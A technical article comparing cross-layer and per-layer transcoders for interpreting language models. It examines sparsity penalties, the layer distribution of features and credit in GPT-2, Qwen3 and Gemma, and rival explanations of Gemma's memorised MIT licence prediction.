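$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(z_i^{\ell}, 0)\cdot \big\|\big[\,w_i^{\ell\to\ell};\; w_i^{\ell\to\ell+1};\; \dots;\; w_i^{\ell\to L}\,\big]\big\|$$

where $z_i^{\ell}$ is the feature's activation before selection and the brackets join all of its decoder vectors. This is the same product as in Anthropic's penalty, but there a large value raises a feature's cost and here it improves the feature's chance of being active. A layer-1 feature that writes equally to all 36 layers scores six times as high as a last-layer feature with the same activation and a decoder vector of the same length. The score is a sensible measure of how much a feature contributes in total, but early features have more layers in which to contribute.

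JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs, has no such quota, so the incentive to write to many layers depends on the sparsity penalty used with it. In their JumpReLU baseline, Zhuo and colleagues penalised the squared gap between the number of active features and a target. That penalty doesn't include decoder length, so a feature can write to more layers without increasing the penalty.

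| Sparsity rule | Cost of an extra decoder vector | Effect of leaving a late layer empty |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with Anthropic's tanh penalty | Small, near zero for strongly active features | Lower penalty |
| JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features | None | Lower penalty while the number is above target |
| TopK within each layer | None | No saving |
| TopK pooled over layers | None, and a better rank if the score includes the joined length | Places become free for other layers |

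Pooling improved the fit. With 32,768 features per layer and 360 active per token, the CLT left 27.6% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained with a quota for each layer and 27.1% with a pooled quota. The replacement score on 100 prompts rose from 0.577 to 0.617. The JumpReLU baseline left 32.2% unexplained even though it had 452 active features per token, and 41% of its features had stopped firing.

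We can't tell from these measurements whether the better CLT is also more faithful, because a shortcut can lower the error by leaving room for other features to be active and raise the replacement score by shortening the paths. Zhuo and colleagues do cite the low sparsity penalty for writing from early layers to explain why their pooled CLT uses more features in the first layers than the difficulty of those layers would suggest.

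### How dictionary width limits shortcuts

Pattern features use up dictionary capacity. An AND of $n$ XORs requires $2^n$ of them just to cover the inputs that make it TRUE. With 15 XORs, they would fill all 32,768 feature slots in one layer of the Qwen3 CLT, while a stepwise solution would need 31 features.

The benefit shrinks at the same time. If all inputs are equally frequent, the feature for the final result is active on only one input in $2^n$, so there is little activity to save. With two XORs, four pattern features save 0.25 active features per input, but with 15 XORs, 32,768 pattern features save only 0.00003. A CLT with a limited dictionary would do better to represent the intermediate steps and use the remaining features for something else.

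But some inputs to a language model are much more frequent than others. A pattern feature reduces the average number of active features per token by roughly the share of tokens on which it is active times the number of later features it makes unnecessary. If a phrase accounts for one token in 10,000 and its feature replaces five later ones, the saving is 0.0005 active features per token. A feature for a phrase a hundred times rarer saves a hundredth as much but needs just as much room. Collapsing a computation therefore saves the most for the room it needs when the computation is on a frequent, narrow pattern, such as a stock phrase or boilerplate. This agrees with Olah's result for repeated data.

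A wider dictionary has room for more such patterns. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no CLT feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the CLT grew. The largest CLT they trained on that model had 30 million features. A lookup table consists of narrow features like these, though narrow features are not necessarily shortcuts.

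Public work on smaller models contains similar cases. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a CLT to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. One feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and suppressed smaller numbers while promoting larger ones. The features gave a somewhat different picture from an earlier study of the same behaviour, in part because they were so narrow, and Lindsey and colleagues say in their 2025 survey that the sparsity objective is the likely reason. They also describe attribution graphs for addition made of lookup features for particular combinations of numbers, although there is separate evidence that transformers place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. Lookup features need not skip a layer, so these examples support the argument that the penalty favours narrow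 patterns more than the argument that writing to more layers adds little to the penalty.

### Charging for each layer separately

If the problem is that joining decoder vectors lowers the penalty, the penalty could instead use the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors. The penalty for $N$ equal writes would then be proportional to $N$ rather than $\sqrt{N}$. The study that ran the Boolean experiment proposed this as the most promising next experiment but had not trained a CLT this way.

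Anthropic's 2024 note on crosscoders had already compared the two versions of the penalty. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of separate lengths in all their experiments. It made the loss comparable to that of separate autoencoders, and it suited the search for features specific to one layer. But they found that the joined length gave a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active features across the whole model. Changing the penalty so that it no longer favours features that write to many layers would therefore lose some of the efficiency that makes CLTs attractive.

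It would also help less than one might hope. In the Boolean illustration without tanh, the full shortcut now has a penalty of 8/16 + 4/16 × (√2 + 1), or 1.10, the same as the table with a layer-1 feature for $i$. The shortcut no longer has an advantage, so training could settle on either. Both penalties are still lower than the stepwise solution's 1.25.

In a comment on the proposal, Jakob Hansen reported that he had tried summed lengths while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and "didn't see much difference in the spread of ...", meaning how unevenly the active features were distributed across the layers. This seems to count against the explanation, because removing the cause of the shortcuts should have moved features back towards the later layers.

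Saturation of tanh could account for the result. The table gives the cost of a second decoder vector of equal length under both versions of the penalty, and the cost of a new feature for comparison:

| Number inside tanh at the start | Second decoder, joined length | Second decoder, summed lengths | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.964 |

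For a weakly active feature, summing the lengths removes nearly all of the reduction in the penalty. For a strongly active one, it raises the penalty for the second write from about 0.03 to 0.035, which is still tiny next to 0.96. The Boolean illustration behaves the same way. With $c = 2$, the penalty is 0.73 for the full shortcut under either version and 0.97 for the table with a layer-1 feature.

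Hansen's comment gives no figures, so we can't tell how many of his features were in the flat part of the curve. The uneven distribution may also have other causes, such as some layers being harder to reconstruct than others. The distribution of features is only an indirect sign of shortcuts. His result shows that this version of the remedy is probably not enough, but it is weak evidence about whether the discount causes shortcuts.

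Hansen also noticed that, as a side effect, the decoder lengths varied more widely, which made it harder to choose a good value for $c$. The formula makes this plausible. In a 36-layer model, a feature that writes equally to every layer has a joined length 6 times that of a feature that writes to one layer, but a summed length 36 times as large. If $c$ is small enough to keep the features that write to the most layers off the flat part of the penalty, features that write to one layer will hardly be penalised. He suggested adding a loss term that penalises decoder length directly.

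One could also apply tanh to each layer's write separately and add up the results. A second write would then add as much to the penalty as a new feature, even for strongly active features. But a Copenhagen feature that persisted through 17 layers would be penalised as much as 17 separate features, so the penalty would do little to favour merging them. No penalty based only on lengths can avoid this conflict, because lengths don't distinguish a copy from a new result.

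### Limiting where a feature can write

Another proposal from the same researchers restricts the architecture instead of changing the penalty. A feature could write only to a window of nearby layers, for example five, instead of to all later ones. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. A feature at layer 1 could no longer write directly to layer 40, so the graph would have to contain some intermediate nodes. Within the window, however, the penalty would still favour features that write to many layers. The Boolean shortcut spans only two layers, so any window wider than one layer would allow it.

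The closest test that involved training appears to be an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on crosscoders rather than CLTs. They assigned each feature a window of $K$ layers and varied $K$ from one layer to the whole model. The loss changed fairly steadily between the two extremes, and no window size kept most of the benefit while using much less computation. A crosscoder with a limited window performed about as well as a smaller, unrestricted one that took the same amount of computation to train. The experiment measured loss, not faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether a window restores missing steps. In the 2025 survey, Lindsey and colleagues still list restricting the range of layers as an open question, and they raise it as a way to save computation.

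Researchers can also restrict what a feature writes instead of how far it writes. For the survey, the researchers trained a variant in which each feature has the same decoder vector at every layer, apart from adjustments to its strength. Such a feature can represent something that persists, but it can't write B to one layer and an unrelated C to the next. The variant did no better than another economical design that performed about as well as PLTs of the same size, so it seems to lose much of the advantage of a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a less rigid restriction. They think one linear transformation for each pair of layers, shared by all features, might capture most of the benefit. Features could then change direction with depth, as they do in crosscoders, but no feature's late output could be learned independently. They proposed this to reduce the number of parameters, though it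 would also make it harder for a CLT to store a separate late answer for each early pattern.

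## Where features and credit sit by layer in GPT-2, Qwen3 and Gemma

If writing to later layers adds almost no penalty during training, a CLT's features should be concentrated in the first layers, and those layers should get most of the credit for the output in attribution graphs. Researchers can test both predictions in real language models, even though nobody knows the true circuits, by counting the active features in each layer and adding up how much each layer's features contribute to the output.

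The published results only partly fit the predictions. In GPT-2 small, features are concentrated in the first layer. In Qwen3-8B, the middle layers have the most features and the last layers have very few. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the credit goes to the first two layers. All of these results are hard to interpret because a CLT that merged repeated features without skipping any steps would also shift feature counts and credit towards the first layers.

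### Active features in GPT-2 small

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on OpenAI's 12-layer GPT-2 small. Both used JumpReLU activations, had 10,000 features per layer, and were trained on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They standardised the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer and tuned the sparsity until about 12 to 15 features per layer were active on average. They then compared the layers by L0, the average number of features active per token.

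In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features (L0) as later layers, and the late layers had especially few. In the PLTs, L0 was similar in every layer.

The PLTs are a control. The uneven distribution in the CLT might reflect the network itself, for example if the output of its first MLP layer were unusually complicated. PLTs would then need more features in that layer too. The control works only if the PLTs are free to be uneven, so the researchers trained all the layers together on the sum of their losses instead of tuning each layer separately. Since PLTs in different layers share no parameters, this amounts to weighting sparsity against error the same way in every layer, which lets a layer use more features if it needs them.

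This makes the GPT-2 experiment the best controlled of the measurements on language models, but it covers only one small model and one dictionary size. The researchers call their evidence from real models preliminary. They matched the two transcoders on the number of active features but not on reconstruction error, so one may fit some layers much better than the other.

### Merging copies has the same effect

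We can't determine from the PLT control why the CLT has so few features in its later layers. Merging the copies of a persisting feature, as the CLT did with the Copenhagen features, also removes features from the later layers and leaves layer 0 unchanged.

Merging alone can have a large effect. Suppose that in every layer after the first, 70% of the active PLT features continue a feature from an earlier layer and 30% are new. A CLT that merged all the continuations and skipped no steps would have only the new features in its later layers, so layer 0 would have 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as many active features as each later layer. This is close to the ratio in GPT-2. The 70% is only an illustration, but unless someone measures the real share, we can't tell from the ratio alone whether the CLT skipped anything.

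Credit in an attribution graph moves in the same way, because it goes to the layer where a feature is encoded. If a feature persists through all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and pushes the output equally from each, a PLT graph gives each layer 1/26 of the credit, or about 4%, so the running total rises in a straight line. A CLT graph gives all the credit to layer 0. Both transcoders write the same vectors to the same layers here, so they are equally faithful.

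Measurements of real CLTs suggest that this matters a great deal. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, calculated what share of a feature's decoder goes to layers after its own. For a feature $f$ at layer $\ell$, the share is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell' > \ell} \big\|W_{\text{dec},f}^{\ell \to \ell'}\big\|^2}{\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \big\|W_{\text{dec},f}^{\ell \to \ell'}\big\|^2}$$

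In two openly available CLTs, one for Gemma-2-2B and one for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, most features had more than 80% of their squared decoder length in later layers. The main exception was a group of late-layer features whose encoders closely match a single neuron of the network. These had only about half of their squared decoder length in later layers.

In Gemma-2-2B, a layer-18 feature can write to its own layer and to seven later ones. If it wrote equally to all eight, its share would be 87.5%. For a layer-0 feature, the figure would be 96%, so a share above 80% isn't in itself a sign of shortcuts. But the result does mean that most of the credit a graph assigns to a CLT layer is probably for vectors written at other layers. The measured share is computed only from the decoder weights, so it does not show how much each write matters for a particular prompt.

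### Qwen3-8B has its peak in the middle

Zhuo and colleagues also report how their CLT with a pooled quota distributed its features over the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Its quota of 360 active features averages 10 per layer. Their CLT with a fixed quota had to use exactly 10 in every layer, so its unexplained variance in each layer roughly indicates how hard that layer is to reconstruct. They number the layers from 1, so their layer 1 corresponds to layer 0 in the GPT-2 experiment.

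| Layer | Variance left unexplained with 10 features in every layer | Active features with the pooled quota |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | roughly 5–12% | 13.8 |
| 16 | over 40% | 14.36 |
| 36 | under 4% | 0.90 |

As expected from the incentive argument, the number of active features falls steadily towards the end of the network and drops below one in layer 36. The first layers fit that argument less well. Layer 3 has more active features than average, but layer 16 has slightly more than layer 3, and most of layers 10 to 22 have between 12 and 14.

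The JumpReLU baseline has a similar but much more uneven profile. The number of active features per layer ranges from 1.35 to 28.49, and the peak is again at layer 16. The pooled CLT's ranking favours early features, but JumpReLU does not use it, so the ranking can't be the only reason the last layers have so few features.

Zhuo and colleagues explain most of the profile by how hard each layer is to reconstruct. From layer 5 to layer 27, the pooled CLT uses more features where the fixed quota left more variance unexplained, with a correlation of 0.85. This explanation fails at both ends of the network. The first layers have more features than their difficulty would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues explain by the small penalty for extra decoder vectors. The last layers have fewer than expected, even though the fixed quota left about 25% of the variance unexplained in much of this part of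 the network. The CLT could use features from earlier layers to reconstruct some of these outputs.

With the pooled quota, the fit improved in the first 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. The largest drop was 2.2 percentage points, in layer 35, so layer 36 lost no more than that when the average number of its own active features fell from 10 to 0.90. The CLT still explains at least 93% of the variance in layer 36's output. Unless layer 36's own features contribute an unusually large share, most of this output must come from features that read the stream at earlier layers.

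The largest improvement, 2.0 points, was in layer 1. Only layer-1 features can write to that layer's output, so the CLT must have either more of them or better ones. Once active, these features can also help reconstruct the other 35 layers. One would expect this trade-off if an early feature helps the training objective more than a late one.

All of this could happen without skipped steps. If layer 36 mostly rewrites information already in the residual stream, earlier features can reconstruct its output without leaving anything out. Zhuo and colleagues trained no PLTs, so we can't tell how many features layer 36 would need if only its own features could be used to reconstruct its output.

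The missing PLTs also affect the measure of difficulty. Both the fixed and the pooled quota were used with CLTs, so under the fixed quota layer 36 can draw on all 360 active features, while layer 1 can draw on only 10. Layer 36 may look easy partly because so many earlier features write to it. A PLT would show each layer's difficulty without contributions from earlier layers.

The peak in the middle is consistent with the incentive argument, because a feature can't use information until attention has brought it to the feature's token position. The incentive should therefore push features to the earliest layer where the information is available, which will often be somewhere in the middle. This would produce the pattern in Qwen3-8B, with many features in the middle layers and almost none at the end. But the difficulty of the middle layers explains the peak equally well.

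We also can't attribute the difference from GPT-2 to depth alone. Zhuo and colleagues trained on 3.2 billion tokens instead of 100 million, used about three times as many features per layer, and controlled sparsity differently. Any of these could have changed where the features ended up.

### Nearly all the credit in the first two layers of Gemma-2-2B

The most extreme result comes from attribution graphs. Lange and colleagues ran prompts through two replacement models of Gemma-2-2B, one built from a CLT and one from PLTs. The prompts were split equally between memorised text such as the MIT software licence, sentences the researchers had made up, and passages from news articles, Wikipedia and other websites. Their write-up gives the number of prompts as 60 in the text but 45 in the plot caption.

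For each graph, they calculated the share of the positive contributions that came from features in the first layers:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive arrows that leave features in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of arrow $e$. $C(n)$ rises from layer to layer and reaches 1 at the end of the network. It rose roughly in a straight line with the PLTs, so every layer contributed a similar amount, but with the CLT it was nearly 1 by layer 1.

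Some of this difference must come from merging copies of the same feature, as with the feature that persists through 26 layers. But if the CLT had only merged copies, features that first arise in layers 2 to 25 would contribute almost nothing to the prediction, and nearly everything that mattered would be present after the first round or two of attention. This is hard to believe for ordinary news text, so I expect the Gemma CLT does something more than merging, although the curve does not show what.

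One possibility is that $C(n)$ misses late contributions, because it includes features but not error nodes. If the CLT reconstructs late layers poorly, part of their output goes into error nodes, and the remaining features are mostly early ones. The curve would then jump at the start even if the CLT had not moved any late computation to earlier layers.

The two transcoders differ in more than their architecture. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski trained the CLT, while the PLTs come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. Nobody matched the two for training data, sparsity or reconstruction error. The CLT version that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined uses plain ReLU, whereas Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. Lange and colleagues had a matched pair for GPT-2 but published the credit curves only for the unmatched Gemma pair.

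Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some evidence against another possibility, that the PLTs are the misleading ones and show late structure that the network lacks. They studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for features whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron in the same layer, so that the feature detects and writes nearly the same things as the neuron. In the last third of the layers, such features made up about 38% of the nodes in attribution graphs for one transcoder and at least 40% for every other one they tested. However, a late neuron may only amplify something that an early layer has already computed, so we can't tell from the match whether the CLT skipped a step or merged copies.

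Comparing the different kinds of prompt could help separate the two explanations, shortcuts and merging. If shortcuts cause the jump, it should be larger for memorised texts than for news articles, because shortcuts should save the most on frequent, narrow patterns. If merging causes it, there is no obvious reason to expect such a difference. The published curves pool all the prompts, which hides any difference between them.

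### Cases where later layers keep their features

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT for GPT-2 small that seems to behave quite differently from Lange's. In its attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", many features start at the last part of "1711" and lead to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. Active features are most concentrated in the later layers.

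The features that contribute most to the predicted year are also in fairly late layers. Goodfire places the strongest input to the prediction "18" in layer 8, where layers run from 0 to 11. The CLT has 49,152 features per layer, so if feature ID numbers run consecutively through the layers, all nine features that Goodfire describes in detail are in layers 7, 8 and 9. If the CLT had moved the whole computation into the first two layers, these features would be earlier.

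Looser sparsity probably doesn't explain the difference, although a CLT that is allowed more active features is under less pressure to limit late ones. Goodfire gives an L0 of 79 without stating whether this is for one layer or for all 12. It is probably for all 12, since Goodfire calls its results consistent with those of Ameisen and colleagues, whose 18-layer CLT had about 88 active features in total. That works out at about 6.6 per layer, which is tighter than the 12 to 15 in Lange's experiment. If the 79 is for one layer, Goodfire's sparsity is much looser than Lange's and could explain why the features are late.

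A better explanation is that the task puts the starting year at an earlier token, so no feature at the final position can respond to it until attention has brought it there, however small the penalty on early features' decoder vectors. The CLT could still have skipped steps between the MLP layers that follow, with features in layers 7 to 9 writing results that the network computes in layers 10 and 11.

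Goodfire's graph is also a different kind of measurement. It shows one prompt after pruning, while Lange and colleagues averaged the number of active features over ordinary text. Layer 0 could have many active features that the graph leaves out because they matter little for the predicted year. Goodfire trained no PLTs for comparison, used ReLU instead of JumpReLU, and chose the nine features by hand from those with the strongest effect on the output. The graph is good evidence that CLTs don't always move everything to the first layers, but it doesn't contradict the GPT-2 averages.

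Image models provide a second counterexample, with a more informative measure. For *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, the researchers trained CLTs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They calculated how much the features of each source layer $i$ contribute to the reconstruction of each target layer $j$:

$$C_{i \to j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle c_{i \to j},\, \hat{y}_j\rangle}{\|\hat{y}_j\|^2}\right]$$

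The vector $c_{i \to j}$ is what the features from layer $i$ write to layer $j$, and $\hat{y}_j$ is the full reconstruction at layer $j$. The angle brackets denote a dot product, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images and token positions. The scores for each target layer sum to 1, but individual scores can be negative when one layer's contribution opposes the rest.

CLIP divides an image into small patches and has one token for each, plus a summary token that collects information about the whole image. For the patch tokens, each layer's own features explained most of its output. For the summary token, credit in the same CLT was spread widely across layers, and several early layers contributed at least as much to the last layer's output as that layer's own features did.

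The researchers checked the scores by removing parts of the CLT's reconstruction of the final layer. On images from 100 categories, removing the source layer with the highest score reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four highest-scoring layers out of 12 left accuracy almost unchanged. This confirms that the scores identify the layers the CLT depends on. It does not show that the network itself depends on them, because the researchers removed only the CLT's contributions and left the network's own earlier layers intact.

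### What a matched comparison would need

To separate skipped steps from merged copies, researchers would need to train a CLT and PLTs on the same network with the same data, dictionary size, activation function and number of training tokens. They would then need to compare the two at equal L0 and again at equal reconstruction error. Both comparisons are needed because merging frees up active features, which a CLT can use to improve the fit, so matching only L0 or only reconstruction error lets the other vary. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show how stable the distribution over layers is.

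The credit calculation should include error nodes and record both the layer where a feature reads and the layer where it writes. The scores from the image experiment already do this for reconstructions, and one could do the same for contributions to the output. If two transcoders reconstruct every MLP layer perfectly, the total that each layer writes towards the output must be the same in both, because the network's own MLP outputs determine it. Any difference in the totals by writing layer would come from reconstruction errors, so only the totals by reading layer can show a difference in how the transcoders explain the computation.

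Researchers could then use the PLTs to estimate how much merging to expect. They could group PLT features in different layers that respond to the same tokens and write in similar directions, then count each group once, at the layer where it first appears. This would give the approximate number of new features in each layer. If the CLT's distribution matched this count, merging would be enough to explain it. If the CLT had far fewer features in late layers than the PLTs had new ones, the missing features would be good candidates for skipped steps. Features can change direction with depth, and PLTs can take shortcuts of their own, so the estimate would be imperfect, but it would replace the invented 70% in the earlier example with a measurement.

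*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy, Kramár and colleagues, 2025) already provides some of the models needed for this test, with transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 270M and 1B and CLTs for both models. One team trained them all with JumpReLU and a penalty on the number of active features, which removes the largest problem with the Gemma-2-2B comparison. However, that penalty doesn't grow when a feature has more decoder vectors, so these models could not test the effect of Anthropic's tanh penalty, which grows less than it would if the decoder lengths were summed. Testing that would require another pair of CLTs that differ only in whether the penalty uses the length of the joined decoder vectors or the sum of their separate lengths, as in the experiment Hansen tried on Qwen 3. Researchers would then compare the features in each layer with the PLT estimate.

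## A memorised software licence explained in two incompatible ways

The MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies much open-source software, includes a sentence listing what users may do with the software. Gemma-2-2B has memorised this sentence, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts " sell" with a probability close to 100%. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues traced this prediction once with PLTs and once with a CLT. In the PLT graph, the model relies mostly on general English grammar and adds a small correction for this text, whereas in the CLT graph it appears to simply recall the text.

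### Two groups of features behind " sell"

In the PLT graph, two groups of late-layer features stand out at " or", the token position where the model makes its prediction. One group, the sell features, raises the scores of every form of the word, such as " sell", " sold", " selling" and " sale". The other group, the verb features, is active on lists of present-tense verbs and raises the scores of present-tense verbs in general, including " edit", " build", " install" and " bake". Both groups raise the score of " sell", which puts it far ahead of every other token.

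To see how the sell features and verb features combine, suppose the sell features add 6 points to the score of every form of "sell", the verb features add 5 to the score of every present-tense verb, and nothing else matters. Then " sell" has 11 points, " selling" has 6 and " edit" has 5. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a lead of a few points becomes a large difference in probability. If these were the only three candidates, " sell" would get 99% of the probability.

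The researchers checked whether the verb features respond to grammar or only to this licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the features are not specific to the MIT licence. But they were not active at those positions in the other nine lists, so the model must have other ways of continuing a list of verbs.

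The researchers then steered two of the verb features, one in layer 22 and one in layer 25, the last layer, by setting them to a chosen strength while the network ran. At −0.7 times their normal strength, the model predicted " selling" instead of " sell". The researchers also invented a licence with its own list of present-tense verbs. The same features were active there, and steering them shifted the model's predictions from present-tense verbs to " publishing", " printing" and " licensing".

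They found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph. In their view, a CLT could reasonably merge a verb feature into an earlier feature that recognises the MIT licence, but only if the verb feature were specific to that licence. They conclude that the CLT has erased a real intermediate step, because the verb features also work on other texts.

### Grammar with a correction, or pure lookup

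In the PLT graph, the verb features get their input directly from the tokens of the listed verbs and from some features for software and legal contexts. The sell features depend on a larger circuit, with one part that recognises the "and/or" construction and another that recognises software licences. They also get direct input from tokens characteristic of the MIT licence, and these direct connections may be the memorised part. In this explanation, the general circuits are always active, and a few lookup features supply the difference between their prediction and the memorised word.

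The CLT graph also has an important late feature that promotes forms of "sell", and a feature active at exactly the commas in this list. But both draw mainly on features in layers 0 and 1, which fits the early concentration of credit in Gemma. Those early features either identify individual tokens or are active on almost any text. A lookup could work this way, without any feature in between recognising a list of verbs, if attention brought token features from many positions to " or" and the late feature responded only when enough of the right ones were present.

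The CLT graph is weaker evidence for recall than it looks, because it includes arrows from features that are active on almost any text. These features can't distinguish the licence from other text, so the arrows don't explain why the model predicts " sell" here. The PLT's verb features are also directly connected to the tokens, so the grammatical path has only one feature between the listed verbs and the prediction. The two accounts differ more in whether they include a general verb feature than in how many steps they have.

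They also lead to different expectations for altered text:

| Change to the text | Grammar with a correction | Pure lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Change the verbs to "publishing, distributing, sublicensing, and/or" | " selling", because the sell features still apply but the present-tense features do not | No particular reason for " selling"; the model keeps " sell" or becomes unsure |
| Replace one verb in the list with another | Little change | A large drop in confidence if the lookup depends on that word |
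| Put a list of present-tense verbs in a recipe | A present-tense verb that suits cooking | No help from the memorised licence |

The invented licence is the only altered text the researchers describe. The model continued it with present-tense verbs, so it can apply the grammar to a list it has never seen. But a model could both store the real licence and have a general rule, using the stored text when the wording matches and the rule when it doesn't. Such a model would use the rule on an altered text even if it had recalled the real licence. Tests of this kind can show which mechanisms the model has, but not which one it uses on the MIT licence.

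### What the steering test leaves open

Steering changes the output of a layer by a multiple of the feature's decoder vector. If no later layer reacts, and leaving aside the final normalisation, the score of token $t$ changes by

$$\Delta s_t = (\alpha - 1)\, a\, (d \cdot u_t)$$

where $a$ is the feature's normal activation, $\alpha$ is the steering factor, $d$ is the decoder vector and $u_t$ is the direction that the output layer reads for token $t$. The formula contains nothing about how the network arrived at its prediction. Adding the same vector would have the same effect in a network that never uses it. This applies especially to the layer-25 feature, because there is no later layer to react. The successful steering therefore confirms that the decoder vectors favour present-tense verbs, but not that the network's own path to " sell" runs through these features.

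The factor of −0.7 adds a further difficulty. A factor of 0 would switch a feature off, while −0.7 subtracts 1.7 times its normal contribution. In the made-up example, the scores become:

| Token | Normal | Verb features at 0 | Verb features at −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " sell" | 11 | 6 | 2.5 |
| " selling" | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| " edit" | 5 | 0 | −3.5 |

Switching the verb features off produces a tie, and " selling" scores highest only when their effect is reversed. The real scores could behave differently, but the published result doesn't show whether the model would still predict " sell" if the features were switched off. A feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so steering at −0.7 also puts the network in a state it may never reach by itself.

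The PLT's reconstruction of layer 22 is a better reason to think that the network writes something like the verb features' output. If the reconstruction is good on this text, then layer 22 does add something that favours present-tense verbs. But the CLT has to match the same output. The two explanations differ over whether layer 22 writes it in response to lists of verbs in general or to this particular licence, and steering the output can't settle that.

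### Why the CLT might have no verb feature

If the incentive argument is right, early CLT features write the verb features' output directly into layers 22 and 25. But the listed verbs are at earlier token positions, and the first attention layers may not move information about enough of them to the " or" token for an early feature to recognise the list.

The CLT may also lack the feature. The software library *circuit-tracer*, which builds attribution graphs (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), lists two CLTs for Gemma-2-2B, the larger of which has 2.5 million features. The CLT that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined has 16,384 per layer, or about 426,000 in total. Lange and colleagues do not specify which size they used. If the verb features appeared in the larger CLT but not in the smaller one, lack of room would be a likely explanation. If they were missing from both, the result would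 be harder to interpret, because a larger CLT also has more room for features that recognise the licence.

The error nodes could help distinguish a shortcut from a gap. A successful shortcut reproduces the output of layers 22 and 25, leaving little error. If the CLT cannot produce the verb features' output, that output should appear in the error nodes for those layers. One could measure how much of each error vector points in the direction of the PLT's verb features.

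The CLT may also have a general verb feature that is inactive on the MIT licence, perhaps because a feature that recognises the licence makes it unnecessary. The researchers describe searching the CLT graph for this prompt, which would not show an inactive feature. If the CLT does have a general verb feature, it should still activate on the invented licence or the 20 verb lists. If no such feature appears there either, the CLT probably lacks one.

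### How a per-layer transcoder can get the mechanism wrong

Lange and colleagues concede that Gemma may really use a shallow lookup for the licence, as the CLT suggests, and that the intermediate structure may be an artefact of the PLT. A PLT has to match each layer's output separately, but this doesn't guarantee that it responds to the same things as the layer it replaces.

Olah's absolute-value network, whose transcoder memorised a repeated vector, shows how this can happen. The network calculates each output coordinate from the matching input coordinate alone, but the memorising feature for the vector $p = (1,1,1,0,\dots)$ has the form

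$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ determine how selectively the feature responds to $p$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, ignoring all other features. For the input $p$, the dot product is 3, ReLU gives 1, and the output is $p$, as it should be. If the first coordinate drops to 0.9, the network's first three outputs are (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature produces (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it makes all three outputs depend on the sum of the three inputs.

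The Jacobian of a layer records this kind of dependence. It is a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. For the first three coordinates near $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah added a penalty for the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. This removed the memorising feature, but some of the other features remained slightly off. He does not recommend matching the Jacobian exactly in real networks, because superposition probably adds small terms to it that a good description should leave out.

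A transcoder could similarly reproduce a layer's output on the exact licence text and still react wrongly when a single word changes. But Olah's transcoder went wrong by memorising instead of applying the general rule the network used. This failure would not produce the PLT's verb features, which are general. It casts more doubt on the PLT graph's direct arrows from licence tokens to the sell features, which look memorised, since the transcoder may have learned those connections itself.

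The opposite error is also possible. Suppose layer 22 has a response specific to the MIT licence and the PLT has no feature for it. The PLT might then approximate the output with its general verb features, because they write in a similar direction. The graph would then show the network using grammar when it had in fact recalled the licence.

### Current evidence on how far to trust either transcoder

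Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely the Jacobians of real PLTs match those of the MLP layers they replace, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices have the same pattern. The pair above would score about 0.58, but the PLTs for Gemma 3 4B scored only about 0.3. The features that closely match a single neuron reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

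Sparsity may not explain the PLT's low score, even though the PLT uses few features and the MLP uses many neurons. In the late layers, the researchers matched or exceeded the full PLT by keeping only each layer's most active neurons, which required no training.

They also trained pairs of PLTs for layer 22 of that model that differed only in their random starting point. When each PLT had 32,000 features, the ones that reappeared in the second PLT accounted for about 30% of all activity. With a million features, the share was about 14%. Most of the features that reappeared matched single neurons.

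In another comparison, they kept only the most active neurons in the MLP layers and added a trained linear correction. This version reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately than the PLTs did, but its next-token predictions were closer to the original model's. Part of what a PLT learns therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without mattering much to the model's behaviour.

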